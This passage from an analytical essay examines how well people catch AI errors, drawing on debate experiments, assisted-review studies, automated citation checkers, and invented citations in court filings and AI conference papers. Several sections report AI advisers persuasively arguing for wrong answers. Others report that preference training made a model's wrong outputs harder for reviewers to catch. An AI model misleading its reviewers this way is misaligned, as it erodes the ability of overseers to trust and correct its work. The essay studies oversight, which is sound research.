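Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If fixing the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If the fix would save only ten minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. A reviewer following this rule would not report many small problems that probably exist, so a report with no comments does not mean the code has no bugs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may still treat such a report as a guarantee.

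### One adviser or two opposed ones

Relying on critiques assumes that the helper is trying to find errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

The study used difficult questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection Wen and colleagues also used. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The AI advisers could read the story, but the human judges could not. Some judges heard a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others heard two advisers argue for opposite answers over three rounds. Software marked which of the advisers' quotations appeared in the story.

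| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

The 78% is an average across judges who heard a right adviser and judges who heard a wrong one. Accuracy was lower with a wrong adviser, so it was below 78% for that group. It was also at least 56%, the figure that would produce the average if judges with a right adviser made no errors. Judges therefore accepted the wrong adviser's answer between 22% and 44% of the time.

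A lone adviser arguing for a wrong answer is much like a polished brief whose cited cases the reader can't check. One side has chosen all the quotations, and the argument may be coherent even if it omits the passage that would refute it. The reader has to realize that something is missing and ask for it. When human judges with a lone adviser chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that they had failed to get the important quotations from the adviser.

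A second adviser has a reason to supply those quotations, just as Avianca's lawyers had a reason to look up the cases cited in *Mata*. When judges with two advisers chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the adviser defending the right one argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The lone adviser in Khan and colleagues' study was easier to check than the *Mata* filing in one respect, because the software exposed invented quotations. Without it, they write, an adviser could make up an alternative story that the judge could not disprove. Their results therefore mainly concern arguments that mislead by selecting and interpreting real passages.

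The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made an AI judge more accurate when two advisers argued opposite sides, because the selection helped arguments for the right answer more, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so these tests are only indirect evidence about people, but they fit the concern that training a model to win approval makes its errors harder to catch when nobody argues the other side.

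Human judges' confidence also helped identify which of their verdicts were reliable. With two advisers and a fixed transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. If they got 12 of every 100 questions wrong overall, about four of the errors were among the 65 confident verdicts and eight among the other 35. Someone who can read the story could therefore catch most of the errors by checking only those 35.

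*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that two opposed advisers helped more than one, this time on disputed factual claims. AI judges had improved by then. Human judges who heard a debate were right 70.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o at 69.8%, while models told to judge as a particular kind of person would reached 78.5%.

### When reviewers expect the AI to be right

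Khan and colleagues' judges had no reason to expect a lone adviser to be right, because half the advisers were wrong. Most reviewers, by contrast, use AI systems that are usually right, and they may fall into confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of simple forms of assisted review in which evaluators knew that the model was usually but not always right. It also reanalyzes data from earlier work that had more optimistic results. The evaluators in that work probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

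Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare assisted review with simply accepting the model's answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who approves everything is too, yet catches no errors. An assisted reviewer who scores 88% may look competent but has done slightly worse than the model alone. Khan and colleagues' judges easily beat that baseline, because always agreeing with the lone adviser would have scored only 50%.

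### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could catch errors made by an AI reviewer. The system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

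The researchers replaced some of EduPanel's scores with planted errors at least two points away from the originals. In the instructions, they warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention any planted errors. They analyzed 26 of these errors and counted an error as caught if an expert gave it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5.

By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They caught undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%). The remaining 56% includes errors that experts gave the middle rating of 3, which meant they neither agreed nor disagreed.

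Suppose reviewers performed equally well with a system that was right 90% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, they would catch four or five of the ten errors and wrongly reject nine correct outputs, so about 85 of their verdicts would be right. If they approved everything, 90 verdicts would be right. The review could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, or if a rejection only leads to a second look.

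The experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% of the time after a correct output. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a faulty output but don't necessarily change their own scores.

This gap between noticing and acting is less worrying than it sounds, because experts rated their agreement with EduPanel's score but could revise only their own earlier score. An expert who saw that EduPanel was wrong could usually respond correctly by leaving their own score unchanged.

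The same inaction would be harmful in the simulated patient inbox, because a physician who felt uneasy about a draft but left it unchanged would have sent the error. Asking reviewers for their own answer first, as Dong and colleagues did, makes inaction safer but loses much of the time a draft is supposed to save.

EduPanel did sometimes flag errors that people had missed. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge it.

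On scores without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the gold label fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's assessments. That improvement is uncertain because no group rated the videos twice without AI, and the researcher who set the gold labels had read EduPanel's comments. With gold labels based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

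### Automatic citation checking

Checking a legal citation is easier to automate than judging a lesson, because the checker can compare the citation with a published decision. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems do this, using a set of 1,300 short legal texts they had built. They took 1,000 of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots, and planted false citations in half of them. The other 300 were statements generated by language models about what a case had decided, and 42 of those were correct.

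They sorted false citations into five types, based on errors in real filings. The last column of the table gives the share that GPT-5 caught when it could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions.

| Type | What is wrong | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | The reference leads to no real case | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% |
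| Wrong page | The case is right but the page number is not | 18.2% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | 82.6% |
| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the statement | 84.0% |

GPT-5 was the best of the five models tested. It caught 82.8% of the false passages overall with search tools and 63.1% without them. The tools help because they let the model check a citation against an outside source. That check was missing when the *Mata* lawyers went back to ChatGPT.

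False alarms were common. Only 47.6% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were among the known errors. For every 100 false passages in the test, it found about 83 and raised about 91 false alarms. If a brief had half as many errors but the same number of correct citations, GPT-5 would find about 41 errors and still raise about 91 false alarms. A false alarm adds little work, since lawyers are supposed to look up every citation anyway. The greater danger is that a lawyer reads only the flagged cases and misses the errors that GPT-5 didn't flag.

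GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers who wrote the briefs had overlooked. In one brief, for example, they had written "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". Human reviewers would have missed errors like these before AI drafting existed, so some false citations in today's filings may be ordinary human mistakes.

The benchmark is probably easier than checking a real brief. Half of its excerpts contain at most two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000. Even on short excerpts, GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps in 36.7% of tests, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Newer models have since outperformed GPT-5 and may search more efficiently. The benchmark also tested the software without lawyers, who may not act on its warnings.

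### Databases that the checker can't open

A citation checker without access to Westlaw or Lexis often can't confirm that a quotation is on page 514 and not page 511. Court decisions are public, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers and free databases usually leave them out, so a better model would not solve this problem.

Decisions missing from CourtListener also cause false alarms. Of the test's 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, GPT-5 flagged 24.0% as false. The weaker Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9%, apparently because Qwen3.5 treated a missing record as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere, and in one test it confirmed a citation by finding it in a court document on a university website.

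People without subscriptions face the same obstacle, and many of those who cite invented cases in court represent themselves. Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They combined their own search with Charlotin's database, so their total does not independently confirm his.

They also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases, using eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. For people using free chatbots, this casts some doubt on Charlotin's explanation that the recent decline in cases is due to better models and tools, though the test did not include models released in 2026. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous and so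 take longer to check.

CanLII is a free database that covers courts throughout Canada, and one Canadian tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". An automated checker can't use CanLII in the same way because the database does not allow access by AI agents, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

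## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. An asterisk marks a share that is not directly comparable with the others because it counts something other than wrong outputs accepted. A dash means there is no figure. Most of the costs in the last column are rough estimates.

| Case | Who judged | Kind of error | Time allowed | Items with errors | Share missed | Decisive check |
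|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Lawyers who signed them | Invented cases | Until the filing deadline | Unknown (14 of 60 cited cases in *Flycatcher*) | Unknown | Look up the case: minutes |
| Legal assignments with o1-preview | Law students | Hallucinations in their own work | – | Unknown | Unknown (11 left in about 254 assignments) | Look up the source: minutes |
| Simulated patient inbox | 20 physicians | Planted errors in drafts | – | 22% | 67% | Reread the message or look up guidance: minutes |
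| Diagnosis with flawed advice | Physicians trained to use AI | Planted wrong advice | 75 minutes for six cases | 50% | Not measured (scores fell 14 points) | Work out the diagnosis alone |
| Simulated flights | 40 students with an aid | Wrong instructions | As events appeared | 12% of events | 65%* | Look at a gauge: seconds |
| Puzzles with a chatbot | Online participants | Tempting wrong answers | No limit | About 50% | 80%* | Solve the puzzle: minutes |
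| Questions about stories | 35 paid readers | Wrong answers, well argued | 3 minutes | At least 40% | 41–47% before preference training, 65–70% after | Read the story: 15 minutes |
| Programs | 10 students | Failures on some inputs | 10 minutes | At least 40% | 30% before training, 48% after | Write a full set of tests: probably far longer than allowed |
| Summaries | Paid raters | Planted flaws | No limit | – | 73%* | Read the whole text |
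| One AI adviser | People who couldn't see the story | Wrong answers backed by real quotations | – | 50% | 22–44%* | Read the story: impossible here |
| Scores for teaching videos | 12 people with teaching experience | Planted wrong scores | – | – | 56%* | Watch the video and score it |

The figures for the inbox and for Wen and colleagues' two tasks are the closest to plain false acceptance rates. The figures with asterisks count wrong advice that people followed, flaws they didn't list, or wrong scores they didn't dispute.

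People miss errors even when checking is easy, so the last column doesn't fully explain the misses. The students in the flight simulator needed only to look at a gauge, and they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

### Not checking and not detecting

An error gets past a reviewer who never checks for it, and it also gets past one who checks and doesn't see it. Let *c* be the chance that a reviewer checks, and *d* the chance that the check exposes the error. The reviewer catches the error only if both happen, so its chance of surviving is

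1 − *c* × *d*.

A reviewer who checks 90% of the time, and catches 95% of errors when checking, misses 14.5% of errors overall. If a second, independent reviewer is just as good, 14.5% of those missed errors get past both, or 2.1% of the total. But if the second reviewer checks only a tenth of the time, 13.1% of errors get past both, which is hardly better than with one reviewer.

The formula also shows whether checking more often or detecting more errors would help more. Someone who checks a tenth of the time lets 90.5% of errors through. Perfect detection would lower that only to 90%, while checking nine times in ten would lower it to 14.5%. Someone who always checks but detects only half the errors can't improve by checking more often.

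The 2.1% is too low, even for two people who never speak to each other. Suppose both always check, and half the errors are easy (*d* = 0.95) and half hard (*d* = 0.1). One reviewer misses 47.5% of them. Squaring that gives 22.6%, but two reviewers would both miss 40.6%, because the errors the first one misses are mostly the hard ones. The first reviewer's signature may also make the second less likely to check, as may have happened in the Chicago lead-paint case, where several people contributed to the motion.

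### Where each case failed

In the court cases about invented citations, the failure was in *c*, because LoDuca, Feldman and Malaty never looked up the invented cases. MacMull found Feldman's errors within two days, so *d* must be close to 1 for a reader with a legal database. If an invented case goes unnoticed, that is therefore mostly evidence that nobody looked it up.

*d* failed most clearly where people demonstrably worked at the task. Wen and colleagues' programmers used more than nine of their ten minutes and still accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs from the model after its preference training. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review and found substantially fewer planted bugs than AI critics did. Khan and colleagues' judges had no access to the story, which limited *d* however hard they tried.

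The physicians with the simulated inbox are harder to classify because we can't tell how many of them sent faulty drafts without reading them. They fixed a third of the faulty drafts, so *c* × *d* was about 0.33. Seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. If all of those had read it, *c* was 1 and *d* was 0.33. If none of them had, *c* was between 0.55 and 0.65, and *d* was between about 0.5 and 0.6. Either way, even the physicians who read the faulty drafts often missed the errors.

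In the puzzles, *c* probably mattered a good deal, since participants who received pay and feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers as those who didn't. The law students and the cardiologists can't be placed in either group, because nobody knows how many errors their tools made.

Misquoted and misdescribed cases fall in between. Hicks lists what it takes to catch each kind of legal mistake. Looking up a citation exposes a fake case, but only careful reading shows that a real case doesn't support the point. Catching a case that a later court has overturned requires a citator, a service that tracks what later happened to each decision. Catching a concession that hurts the client requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

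So *c* can vary with the type of error, even for the same reviewer. Someone who looks up every citation but reads none of the decisions has a *c* of 1 for invented cases and 0 for misdescribed ones. The firm in the Chicago case may have rechecked its motion this way. Such a reviewer did check the work, but could have detected the remaining errors by reading the decisions.

Some errors can't be found by looking up citations. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), two litigators describe an opposing brief whose citations were all real but whose arguments had no connection to the facts in the record. They also received a lawsuit quoting contract terms that were not in the contract. A reader with the contract could catch the false terms quickly, but would need to know the record to notice that an argument doesn't fit it.

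### Why court counts give no miss rate

The number of court cases on record is the product of four quantities: the number of filings people write with AI, the share of drafts that contain invented material, the share of those that reviewers fail to correct, and the share of the resulting faulty filings that a court discovers and writes about and a researcher then finds. Only the third is a miss rate, and it can't be calculated from the case count because nobody has measured the other three. Charlotin's 2,334 cases would be consistent with about 4,700 faulty filings if half are discovered and recorded, or about 47,000 if one in 20 is.

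The share of cases that gets found clearly varies by place. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three US counts from early June 2026. Charlotin had 1,058 cases, Lexis had put a warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 and Westlaw 152. Federal records are easier to search, and even in Charlotin's count federal courts supplied about two-thirds of the cases, although, as Hicks notes, people file the vast majority of US lawsuits in state courts.

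More people are also looking for these cases. Charlotin now relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert. Westlaw has given the misuse of AI its own heading in its index of US law, and in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Such efforts can raise the count even if lawyers are no more careless than before. Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026, and some of that growth must have come from his starting to collect them.

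Lee also warns against using his collection to compare groups. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries concern people without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers. These shares don't show which group is more likely to make an error in a filing prepared with AI, because the number of such filings each group makes is unknown.

The record is probably also skewed toward errors that are easy to prove. LawDistrict classed 53% of documented errors as invented cases and 26% as misdescriptions. If courts notice every invented case but only 30% of misdescriptions, there are about 87 misdescriptions for every 53 invented cases. The 30% is a guess, but any figure below about half would make misdescriptions the more common error.

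### Why laboratory rates may mislead too

Experiments solve the counting problem because the researchers know every error. But most of them make errors common. In the studies in the table, between 12% and about half of the items were wrong, because a study with one error in 300 outputs would need thousands of judgments to measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity most closely in visual search, where people look for something like a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Targets are rarer in their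 real work than in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Some of this would happen to a perfectly attentive reviewer. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, measured as a score. Correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer flags anything above a threshold. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

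1 + ln((1 − *w*) / *w*) / 2.

It rises as errors become rarer, because a suspicious-looking output is then more likely to be a correct one that happens to look odd.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong is the same in every row. The table is calculated as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold at 10% goes back to 1 and the reviewer misses only 16%. High stakes can therefore cancel the effect of rarity in theory, but they seem to cancel only part of it in practice. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that rarity had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

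Attention also suffers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This makes *c* and *d* harder to tell apart, because someone who looks at the screen while thinking of something else appears to be checking but isn't.

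*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help searchers find rare targets. Working in pairs did not improve detection, and neither did forcing people to slow down. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The failure of pairs is another reason to doubt the 2.1% figure for two independent reviewers.

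This evidence suggests that reviewers miss a larger share of errors in jobs where errors are rare than laboratory miss rates indicate. The argument relies on analogy, though. Reading a memo is not much like scanning an X-ray, and a lawyer who looks up every citation doesn't depend on spotting the suspicious ones. A higher miss rate also need not mean more harm, because there are fewer errors to miss. In Wolfe's experiment, the rates work out to 35 missed targets per 1,000 trials when half the trials had a target, and three per 1,000 when 1% did.

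It is harder to tell whether the other two differences make laboratory miss rates too high or too low. Low stakes probably make participants less careful than professionals, which would make the rates too high. Fixed time can raise or lower them. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes for a story that takes 15, whereas a lawyer can spend an afternoon on a brief but may spend no time on its citations.

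### Invented references in accepted papers

Scientific papers are a second field record, and a better one in an important respect, because researchers can search every reference in every accepted paper, including those nobody complained about.

NeurIPS is one of the largest AI conferences, and at least three reviewers judge each paper. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025. They confirmed 100 invented references and listed them under 53 papers (1.1%), though elsewhere they count 51 papers. Their company, GPTZero, sells the checking software and so benefits from finding many, but it published the list for anyone to verify.

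A reader could tell that some of these references were fake without looking them up. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname", another listed John Doe and Jane Smith, and several had identifiers ending in "XXXX". In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. He argues that reviewers missed them because each was false in several ways at once, which made it look plausible. That may be true of the four he classed mainly by an identifier that leads to a real but different paper, since a reviewer who clicks the link might be satisfied, but it is a poor explanation for "Firstname Lastname". A wholly invented reference also has an invented title almost by definition, so finding several kinds of falsehood in it does little to explain why reviewers missed it.

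NeurIPS had told its reviewers to flag hallucinations that year, according to the board's statement in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board added that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author might only have asked a language model to format a half-remembered citation. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, read this as an admission that the field doesn't take its own papers seriously. The board is right that the experiments in such a paper may be sound, but that hardly matters for measuring review, because an invented reference, like an error planted by researchers, shows whether anyone checked the reference list.

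The language technology conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) from three ACL conferences in 2024 and in 275 (2.59%) from the same three in 2025, including workshop papers. These are minimum figures because the researchers followed up only references that pointed to the association's archive or to one preprint server and had no match in their databases.

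The organizers of ACL's 2026 conference were stricter than the NeurIPS board. ACL said that reviewers had already noticed many nonexistent references, which led to rejections. A final automated check, with people confirming each result, then found them in over 100 accepted papers. ACL rejected those papers too and required them to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR ran a similar check on its 2026 submissions, with at least three people examining each flagged paper, and rejected every confirmed case. ICLR (2026) gives no separate count of these cases, but they are among the 779 submissions, out of 19,525, that it rejected for breaking its rules. GPTZero reported that its earlier scan of 300 of ICLR's 2026 submissions had found 50 invented references, some in papers with an average rating of 8 out of 10.

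These checks fit the idea that *c* failed and *d* did not, because the invented references came to light once somebody searched for every reference. Searching takes work, however. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged had an invented reference. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 flagged citations, of which 739 were invalid.

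Xu and colleagues also found invalid citations in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The earlier period begins before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be responsible for all of the invalid citations.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references and estimated the miss rate itself. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. If each paper had three independent reviewers, all equally likely to get an invented reference removed, then (1 − *c* × *d*)³ = 0.853, where *c* is the chance that a reviewer looks up a reference and *d* is the chance that a lookup exposes an invented one. That makes *c* × *d* about 5%. If *d* is 95%, each reviewer would have looked up roughly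 one reference in 18.

That figure is only a rough guide. The sample excludes papers that journals rejected because of their references, which would make reviewers look worse than they are. Authors may also have removed some invented references themselves, which would make reviewers look better. Still, even if *c* were several times as high, most references would go unchecked. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' survey, in which 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

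### Negligence or inability

Someone could accept all this and still say that court cases are the wrong place to learn about human oversight of AI. The lawyers skipped a check that takes minutes, that their profession requires and that would have exposed the errors. Some went on filing invented cases after a warning. On this view, the lawyers were negligent and should be disciplined, but their cases don't show whether a diligent person can judge work that is hard to judge, which is the difficult question about oversight. The court record is also a skewed sample because it leaves out the lawyers who checked.

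As an argument about *d*, this is correct. Nothing in *Mata* or *Flycatcher* supports the claim that people can't recognize AI errors.

But an error survives just as easily when *c* is low, and the peer reviewers are evidence that low *c* isn't limited to bad lawyers. Conferences choose them for their expertise, and many at NeurIPS study the systems that invent references. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in untraceable references came mainly from many papers with a small share each, so a few reckless authors don't account for most of the errors.

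Careful people also have a reason to stop checking when errors are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of the references in one large preprint archive were invented by August 2025. At that rate, a reviewer would have to look up about 256 references to find an invented one, which would take more than four hours at a minute each. In Feldman's brief, a reader would have needed about four lookups per invented case. Even when each check is quick, people who keep finding nothing will be tempted to give up. Calling this negligence assigns blame, but an organization that relies on human review still has to expect it.

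The reply is weak in one respect, because reviewers share responsibility for a paper while a lawyer personally certifies a filing, so reviewers may check less than people with a clear duty would. But authors have that duty for their own papers, and 41.5% of those in Xu and colleagues' survey admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were much rarer in papers by larger teams. This may be because more coauthors mean more chances that someone checks, or because larger teams use AI differently.

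Low *c* is easier to fix. A conference can search for every reference, as ACL and ICLR did, and a court could do the same for every citation in a brief. But this search wouldn't flag a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support, and Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than invented ones.
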